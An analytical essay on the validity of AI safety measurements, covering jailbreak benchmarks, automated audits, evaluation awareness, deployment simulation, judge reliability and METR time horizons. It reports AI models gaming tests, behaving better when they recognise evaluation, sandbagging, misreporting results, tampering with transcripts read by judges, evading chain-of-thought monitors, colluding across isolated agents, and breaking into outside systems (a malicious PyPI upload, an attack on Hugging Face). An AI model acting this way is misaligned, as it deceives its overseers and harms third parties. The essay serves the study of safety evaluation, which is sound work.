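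There is also a strong case for running the same attacks on every model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. FAR.AI complains that developers have usually compared a new model with their own previous one. That comparison shows whether the new model is an improvement, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with rivals.

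MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has designed a standard test that uses publicly known attacks. Its *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* defines a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's normal safety score and its score under attack. Using the same criteria for both scores isolates the effect of the attacks, but a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a safer system. A system that falls from 95% to 85% has a gap of ten points. One that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only five, but it gives far more unsafe answers, with or without an attack.

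Standard attacks also become easier to prepare for. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact versions already. Now that the developers have FAR.AI's full report, they can block the adapted versions too. FAR.AI wants them to, because it aims to bring every company up to a minimum standard. But a better score on the same attacks next year could then mean either stronger safeguards in general or a few specific repairs. FAR.AI says it withheld some attacks, and running those on the repaired models would show which explanation is right.

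## Misbehaviour rates from tests that models can recognise

Refusal and attack success rates measure what a model does when someone wants it to cause harm. A model can also cause harm without being asked to, for example by lying to its user, hiding a mistake or breaking into a computer to finish a task. Developers estimate how often a model does this by putting it in invented situations and counting how often it misbehaves. But recent models often recognise these situations as tests, so a low rate may mean that a model behaves well in general or only that it behaves well when it recognises a test.

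### How an automated audit produces a score

Anthropic bases much of its published assessment of new models on an automated behavioural audit. In a typical audit, researchers give one language model, the auditor, a short brief, such as finding out whether the tested model would cover up an accounting error. The auditor plays the user and invents the company's emails and files as the tested model asks for them. A second language model, the judge, reads the transcript and grades it for deception, sabotage and other behaviours. The researchers average the grades across sessions and may combine the averages into one score for misaligned behaviour.

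The audit of Claude Mythos Preview used about 30 metrics and 2,300 sessions, according to *Overview*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model). The model improved on essentially every safety metric.

An audit of 2,300 sessions will reveal common problems. If a serious behaviour never occurred in 2,300 independent sessions, its true rate would probably be below 0.13%, by the 3/n rule that FAR.AI applied to jailbreaks. An agent that carried out 100,000 tasks a day could still show that behaviour 130 times a day. The limit also applies only to situations like the ones the auditor invented.

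Averages can hide the worst results. Suppose a judge grades 100 sessions per model for deception, from 1 (none) to 10 (severe). One model gets a 10 once and a 1 in the other 99. Another gets a 2 in nine sessions and a 1 in the rest. Both average 1.09, although the first model deceived someone severely and the second engaged only in minor deception.

Anthropic's summaries of these tests mostly compare models with each other. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview, and ahead of all earlier Claude models. In July, it called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, and it later described Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression. None of these comparisons is an estimate of how often a model will misbehave in use.

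### What recognition does to a score

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes the model's behaviour, scores differ for a reason other than the tendency to misbehave. Messick called this kind of difference construct-irrelevant variance.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 30% of an audit's scenarios as tests, its measured rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%. A successor with the same tendencies that recognises 90% of the scenarios will have a measured rate of 1.9%. It will look almost four times safer but misbehave just as often in real use.

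Researchers measure models' awareness of being tested in several ways. They search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for remarks about being tested. They also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test, or look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. These methods can give very different results. A model may recognise a test without writing about it, and asking whether a transcript came from a test suggests that possibility to the model.

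Awareness of being tested has become more common. Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts, according to *Overview*. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research, the rates range from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for experimental models. These figures come from different tests, so the trend is more reliable than any comparison between them.

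Chinese models show the same trend. The lab Neo Research found test awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

Models can learn to recognise tests without being taught to. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in March 2026 that reasoning about things such as oversight increased while OpenAI was training o3 and later models to be more capable. OpenAI said on 3 December that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* adds that OpenAI sees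 more test awareness in each new generation, so a scenario that seemed real to one model may look staged to the next.

### Experiments that change what the model believes

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts its score only if that awareness changes its behaviour. Researchers can check this by keeping the task the same and changing what the model believes about it.

The easiest way to check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task with a tempting shortcut, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated much less, while Fable 5.1 hardly changed. The work took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice chose the wording that had seemed most telling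 in earlier tests, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study of long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for, whether accurately or not, made a large difference.

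Researchers can also interfere with the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage of the system card quoted in a forum thread by Ivanov. The researchers found a pattern of activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, suppressed it, and repeated the audit.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Added a sentence about a benchmark of behaviour | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs |
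| Claude Fable 5.1 | Added the same sentence | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Named respect for warnings as the test's purpose | Succeeded 92% of the time |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Named resistance to prompt injection as the purpose | Succeeded 18% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Suppressed an internal sign of being tested | Misaligned behaviour rose moderately |

SEIKOURI reports the GPT-6.1 Sol figures from OpenAI's study. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. A model watching for such attacks may mistake a genuine warning in a file for one and ignore it, which would explain the 18%. Such a failure reflects how the model understood the test more than whether it respects warnings. Similar misunderstandings happen in real work. One of OpenAI's internal agents disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send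 Slack messages also applied to the alerts.

The Opus 4.6 experiment is good evidence that awareness of being tested had lowered the model's audit score, because random changes to its activity had much smaller effects than suppressing that awareness. With awareness suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but less often than Sonnet 4.5. This isn't a fair ranking, because the researchers didn't suppress awareness in the other three models. Hobbhahn similarly said in his 2025 talk that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

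Awareness of being tested can make models look less safe as well as safer. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real work, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Readers therefore can't treat a published misbehaviour rate as a minimum, because it may be too low or too high and they can't tell which from the rate alone.

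### Forecasts from real conversations

Awareness would matter less if the test looked exactly like normal use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to achieve this with old conversations:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, after removing identifying details.
2. Delete the existing model's last reply and have the new model write one instead.
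3. Have a judge model label each new reply for known types of misbehaviour.
4. Treat the share of replies with each label as a forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same labels to real traffic and compare.

The simulated conversations apparently look real to GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. Since the 5.4% are false alarms, the model was probably not detecting the simulation at all. It classified traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, but OpenAI's examples are coding benchmarks, which are easy to recognise. It might recognise an alignment audit less often.

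This method also provides the criterion evidence that most safety scores lack. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release.

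The simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in seven of them. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15.

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast that nothing would change might also correlate strongly, because some types of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against that forecast. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 types but no better on average (p = 0.66), so the data did not support their first hypothesis. It was better in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed substantially, but a developer can't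 know before release which cases those will be.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between simulated and real tools, and they expect to be able to reduce these differences.

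The same type of judge labelled both the simulated and the real replies. If it can't detect subtle lies, it will miss them in both, and the forecast will still look accurate. The results therefore support the claim that the simulation predicts how the judge will label replies after release, but they don't test whether those labels are correct.

The method also can't measure how often rare disasters happen. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The main experiments replaced only one reply at a time, while an agent can go wrong over hundreds of steps.

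For agents, OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions and had another model imitate the tools. Once that model had access to the original session and the relevant files, the simulations passed as real to a detector 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% and close to the 50% expected by chance. This is promising, but the method depends on records of similar work, which aren't available for uses that don't exist yet.

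Outsiders mostly can't run these tests because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually can't share private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to be a useful check on a developer's own figures.

### Whether the scores warned of the 2026 incidents

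In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. These incidents are the closest thing to an independent check on misbehaviour scores.

Anthropic examined four incidents in September. In each, Claude was doing a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving a secret from a target computer. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

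In June, Anthropic had described this model's behaviour as better than that of nearly all its predecessors. It later concluded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The main reason was poor content validity, because its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

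Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company had found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one run in 23,500. These figures don't conflict, because they describe different mixtures of models and situations. A single "misbehaviour rate" therefore means little unless the developer says which situations it covers.

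Testing fared better with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR was trying to measure how long a task the model could complete, a kind of score that the next section covers. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

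Less than two weeks later, OpenAI started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and some on an unreleased model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had received tasks that a mistake had made impossible. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

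METR's June finding gave some warning, since it showed that the model would look for hidden information about how testers scored it. The finding did not indicate that hundreds of agents would cooperate or that they would attack another company. Because the unreleased model also took part in the attack, it is hard to know how much GPT-5.6 Sol's own tendencies contributed.

The UK's AI Security Institute published its own measurements of how often models cheat in late July, after the attack and so too late to serve as a warning. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of the institute's cybersecurity tests and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These figures support METR's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol.

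In these incidents, believing they were in a test did not make the models behave well, which complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and used this to justify the attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model may be more careful when it recognises an ordinary audit, but in a hacking exercise it may decide that its actions have no real consequences.

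The Mythos 5 case disproves the claim that a good audit score rules out severe misbehaviour, but a handful of incidents can't show how well scores predict incidents in general. Suppose four models, two with good scores and two with bad ones, faced the same risks, and two of them caused incidents. Even if the scores had no predictive value, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two were the low-scoring models.

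Real incidents are harder to interpret because the models didn't have the same opportunities to misbehave. Claude got onto the internet because of someone else's configuration error, and a worse model without that opportunity would have a clean record. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were sharing plans, so their attack is closer to one incident than to 700. The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly companies search. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, and the company later scanned about 481 million transcripts to check for others.

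### Whether the judges are reliable

Every rate in an automated audit depends on a judge model's labels. Developers can check how reliable these labels are by having several judges label the same transcripts, but the obvious measure of agreement, the share of labels that match, is misleading when misbehaviour is rare.

Suppose two judges each flag 20 of 1,000 transcripts for sabotage, and only ten of those are the same. They agree on 980 transcripts, or 98%. But two judges who each flagged 2% at random would agree about 96.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

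kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.980 − 0.961) ÷ (1 − 0.961) ≈ 0.49

The 98% agreement rate is therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. When one judge flags a transcript, the other agrees half the time.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance, of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system can be released. In its survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no such statistic. Caban selected papers partly to illustrate known faults, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field, but it shows that the omission is common even in prominent work.

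Caban also argues that faults in the tasks, the simulated users and the judges compound. If these stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the final score keeps 42% at most. Caban calls this a heuristic, and it is unclear what "42% of the valid signal" would mean in practice. His individual examples are more persuasive, such as a benchmark on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

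Agreement between judges doesn't help if the same thing fools all of them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought. They caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

People can make the same mistake. When peralice read runs that a judge had marked as cheating, the explanations from Fable 5.2 were so convincing that the judge seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

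Models can also tamper with what the judge reads. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. There was too much text for people to read, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

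### The case for comparing models tested alike

Developers can reply that a biased score is still useful for comparing models. If every model goes through the same scenarios with the same judge, many of the errors should affect all of them equally. Anthropic's results give this some support. The audit ranked Opus 5 above Mythos 5 in July, before Anthropic had built the test that recreates the PyPI incident, and Opus 5 did much better on that test too. The two results support each other, but both tests were Anthropic simulations, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

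Testing two models in the same way isn't enough for a fair comparison if one recognises the tests more often than the other. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1 without the sentence about a benchmark, and the gap was 46 points with it. Both comparisons treated the two models identically. On tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it exploited an accidental flaw in a coding task, and peralice tentatively thinks it lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

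More realistic scenarios should reduce this problem, but developers will have to keep improving them as models get better at spotting tests. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity rather than relying on what it writes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity differed between tests and real use, and that its awareness of being tested had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. For Mythos 5, such methods gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. These methods are not yet precise enough to correct a score, but they can give a rough idea of how wrong it might be. Developers could also publish each misbehaviour rate alongside the rate with the model's awareness suppressed, which Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.6 made possible. If the two rates differ widely, the first deserves little weight.

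## Task length and capability levels in company safety frameworks

The safety frameworks of the largest AI companies depend mainly on what a model can do, rather than on how often it misbehaves. A safety framework is a company's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. For example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon needs better protection against theft and misuse than one that couldn't. Anthropic published its framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own.

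The best-known number for a model's ability to work alone is METR's time horizon. It is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. People often take a longer horizon to mean more dangerous autonomy.

### From test results to a safety level

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measurement model, which links a construct, in this case catastrophic risk, to its indicators. These include the AI model's capabilities, its results on tests about weapons, what red teams got it to do, and how the company stores and deploys it.

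Anthropic combined these into an AI Safety Level (ASL), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered narrow systems such as chess programs, and ASL-2 covered the general-purpose models of the time. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it had a low-level ability to replicate itself.

These levels are ordinal. They rank models but have no unit, so nobody can say how much more dangerous ASL-3 is than ASL-2. The scheme did avoid one fault of COMPL-AI's overall score, because a single dangerous capability was enough for ASL-3. A model couldn't offset skill with weapons by being bad at copying itself.

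Kasirzadeh questions both the validity and the reliability of the levels, and raises six challenges to the policy, five of which bear on measurement.

Anthropic defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that a model directly caused, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition leaves out disasters to which several models contribute, each harmless alone, and disasters that a model causes indirectly, for example by setting off an arms race. The frameworks have improved a little. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI development, which captures the joint effect of many models. But companies also still assess models one at a time, as in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

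The upper levels were also undefined. Anthropic had not yet specified ASL-4 and left open how many levels would come after it. Later frameworks are better in this respect. OpenAI's April 2025 version describes both of its levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk it tracks.

Kasirzadeh also objects that Anthropic didn't justify its numbers. If a company can argue for a threshold of 100,000 deaths instead of 10,000, it may be able to put its model at a lower level. The objection still applies even though OpenAI's 2025 framework uses nearly the same figures, because two companies choosing similar numbers doesn't justify them. But it probably matters less than Kasirzadeh suggests. No test of a model produces an expected number of deaths, so moving the threshold would change few of the tests.

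The remaining challenge, as true now as in 2023, is that red teaming depends on the testers' skill and can't cover every input. A model may also do badly on purpose, a problem Kasirzadeh doesn't discuss. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR chooses tasks that are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from questions that take a person a few seconds to projects that take more than 20 hours.

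METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks had no usable timings, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

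The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × d))

Here d is the number of doublings from the task's length to the model's horizon, and is negative if the task is longer. The curve has the same shape as the one in item response theory, but human time replaces each item's estimated difficulty.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 240-minute task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so d is −1 and the probability of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 120 ÷ 2^2.31, or about 24 minutes.

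| Chance of success | Task length for this model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25 hours |
| 35% | 4 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds |

A 50% success rate has no special significance for safety. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs a rate closer to 99%, while an attacker who can keep trying might need only 10%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

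Retrying helps an attacker less than the table suggests, because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at about a third.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, but METR also warns that it is commonly misread as the time a model can work alone. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

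### How certain the estimates are

In March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The interval is so wide because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. METR (2026) tested how much its estimates depend on reasonable choices in the analysis. The figures below for capping and noise come from applying METR's typical percentage changes for recent models to Opus 4.6.

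| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | about 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve has to be shallow to fit those failures. Replacing them with successes makes the curve steeper, which nearly doubles the 80% horizon but, oddly, shortens the 50% horizon.

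The large fall when METR left out the public tasks came almost entirely from five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects the fall mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Changing the tasks can also raise a score. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% when METR (2026) revised the suite in January.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's professionals took twice as long as they should have on every task, all the horizons would double but the growth rate would stay the same. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*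 estimates a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate.

Equal steps on the scale aren't equally difficult, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well across the whole suite, but hardly at all among tasks that take between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether the relationship holds for tasks longer than those METR has tested. The horizon is better for ranking models than for measuring how much more capable one is than another.

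METR updated its measurements on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

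### Whether a longer horizon means more dangerous autonomy

A short horizon used to be good evidence that a model couldn't do much harm by itself, because a model that usually fails at ten-minute software tasks is very unlikely to run a hacking operation for a week. Leading models now normally have long horizons, and a long horizon is much weaker evidence that a model could do much harm by itself.

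One reason is that the tasks come from a few fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at others, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model acting against its operators might need to deceive people or obtain money, and its software horizon is weak evidence of its ability to do either.

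The human times also come from professionals who had no background in the project they were given, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who knew the code would often be faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Automatic scoring probably also makes the models look more capable. METR found that they perform substantially worse when assessors judge the work as a whole. Companies' own data also suggest shorter horizons for real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,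 2026), and none met the standard it expects of employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap at a factor of 33 for OpenAI's internal work and 41 for Google's, at an 80% success rate. These factors are less reliable than they look, because the METR side of the comparison was extrapolated from a different capability index rather than measured. METR never said that its horizon applied to all work, but Naam is right that anyone who uses it to predict what a model can do in an office will be badly misled.

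Breaking into a computer resembles METR's tasks more than ordinary employment does, because the attempt either works or doesn't and the attacker usually knows little about the target beforehand. The horizon could therefore greatly overstate how well a model does office work and still be a fair guide to its ability to carry out some cyberattacks.

Training may widen the gap between how well models do on tested and untested work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in an earlier version of the suite were in the range that mattered for the best models. Most were hacking puzzles or machine-learning problems, which AI companies train for anyway. Solving one or two more of them could lengthen a model's horizon considerably, even if the company had no intention of gaming the chart. The model would be better at those tasks but might not be better at other work.

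The horizon measures a model's ability, not its inclination. Two models with 12-hour horizons pose different risks if one stops when it meets a restriction and the other looks for a way around it. Inclination matters less for deliberate misuse, where a person supplies the intention and the main question is whether the safeguards hold. When a model acts on its own, evidence about its inclination matters at least as much as its horizon.

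A model's inclinations can also distort the measurement. A model that cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, may pass tasks it can't really do, so METR has people review suspicious runs before it calculates the horizon. A model that holds back will look less capable than it is. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, so a low score may not always reflect low ability.

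### Task length as a trigger

None of the laws covered so far uses task length as a trigger. The EU's criteria for designating a model mention its autonomy but don't set a number of hours, and California's law relies on computing operations and revenue.

Anthropic came closest to defining a capability level by task length. The October 2024 version of its policy included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. A model that reached the checkpoint would not move to a higher safety level, but Anthropic would start testing it for a more serious threshold, the ability to automate AI research.

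OpenAI has used task length to define a goal rather than a danger. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate. Without one, task length is a weak threshold, because the hypothetical model above could also be said to do 25-hour tasks even though it succeeds at them only one time in ten.

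Anthropic's current policy uses a rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Capabilities must be improving, or expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research rather than more computing power.

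In early November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A few days later, METR published the results of a long investigation inside the company. Capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems. Cotra, who didn't work on the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

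Anthropic and Cotra applied the same definition to the same company in the same week and disagreed. This is a small example of the reliability problem Kasirzadeh described, and outsiders can do little to settle it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

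"Twice as fast" also makes sense only on a scale where equal gains mean equal progress. Mowshowitz's summary cites Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and has no natural unit. If a company's models gain ten points in one year and 20 in the next, the rate of progress has doubled only if the later points are as hard to gain as the earlier ones. If the later points are half as hard, the rate hasn't changed. Nguyen and Fithian's finding about the stretch between two and 30 minutes shows that equal gains can differ in difficulty even on a scale with a familiar unit.

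### When a model passes every test

A company can show that a model is below a capability level by showing that the model fails tests that any model at that level would pass. Once the model passes them all, the company can no longer make this argument, but the model hasn't necessarily reached the level, because the tests may have been too easy.

One cautious response is to assume that a model needs stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. Anthropic could do this because the safeguards were ready.

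Companies can also ask their staff to judge what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the company surveyed 16 of its staff. None thought that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. This question is much closer to the construct than a coding benchmark is, and the staff used the model every day. But they worked for a company that would have faced stricter requirements if they had said yes, and nobody had checked how accurate such judgments are. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to about one in six of all staff thinking that the model could be made into such a replacement.

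Outside investigators have less of a conflict of interest than the company, but they depend on it for access. METR's investigation of Anthropic probably produced better evidence about automated research than any benchmark could, but it took months and would be hard to repeat before every release.

### Numerical thresholds and false precision

Numerical thresholds are attractive because they are harder to reinterpret after the fact, but time-horizon estimates are far less exact than figures given to the minute suggest. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon above eight hours. Opus 4.6 would be covered, with an estimate of 11 hours and 59 minutes. If the regulator used only private tasks, a reasonable way to guard against models that have seen the answers, the estimate would be 7 hours and 11 minutes and the model would be exempt.

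A usable threshold would have to specify the tasks, the success rate and how to handle uncertainty. For example, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model would need the safeguards if an eight-hour threshold applied to the upper end of the interval, but not if it applied to the lower end. The choice depends on whether missing a danger is worse than requiring an unnecessary safeguard.

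Kasirzadeh favours caution for the higher levels, with larger safety margins and the burden of proof on the developer. An upper-end rule would provide this caution. It would also give companies a reason to pay for better tests, since a narrower interval could mean they don't need the safeguards. The drawback is that poor tests would sometimes lead companies to apply safeguards to harmless models.

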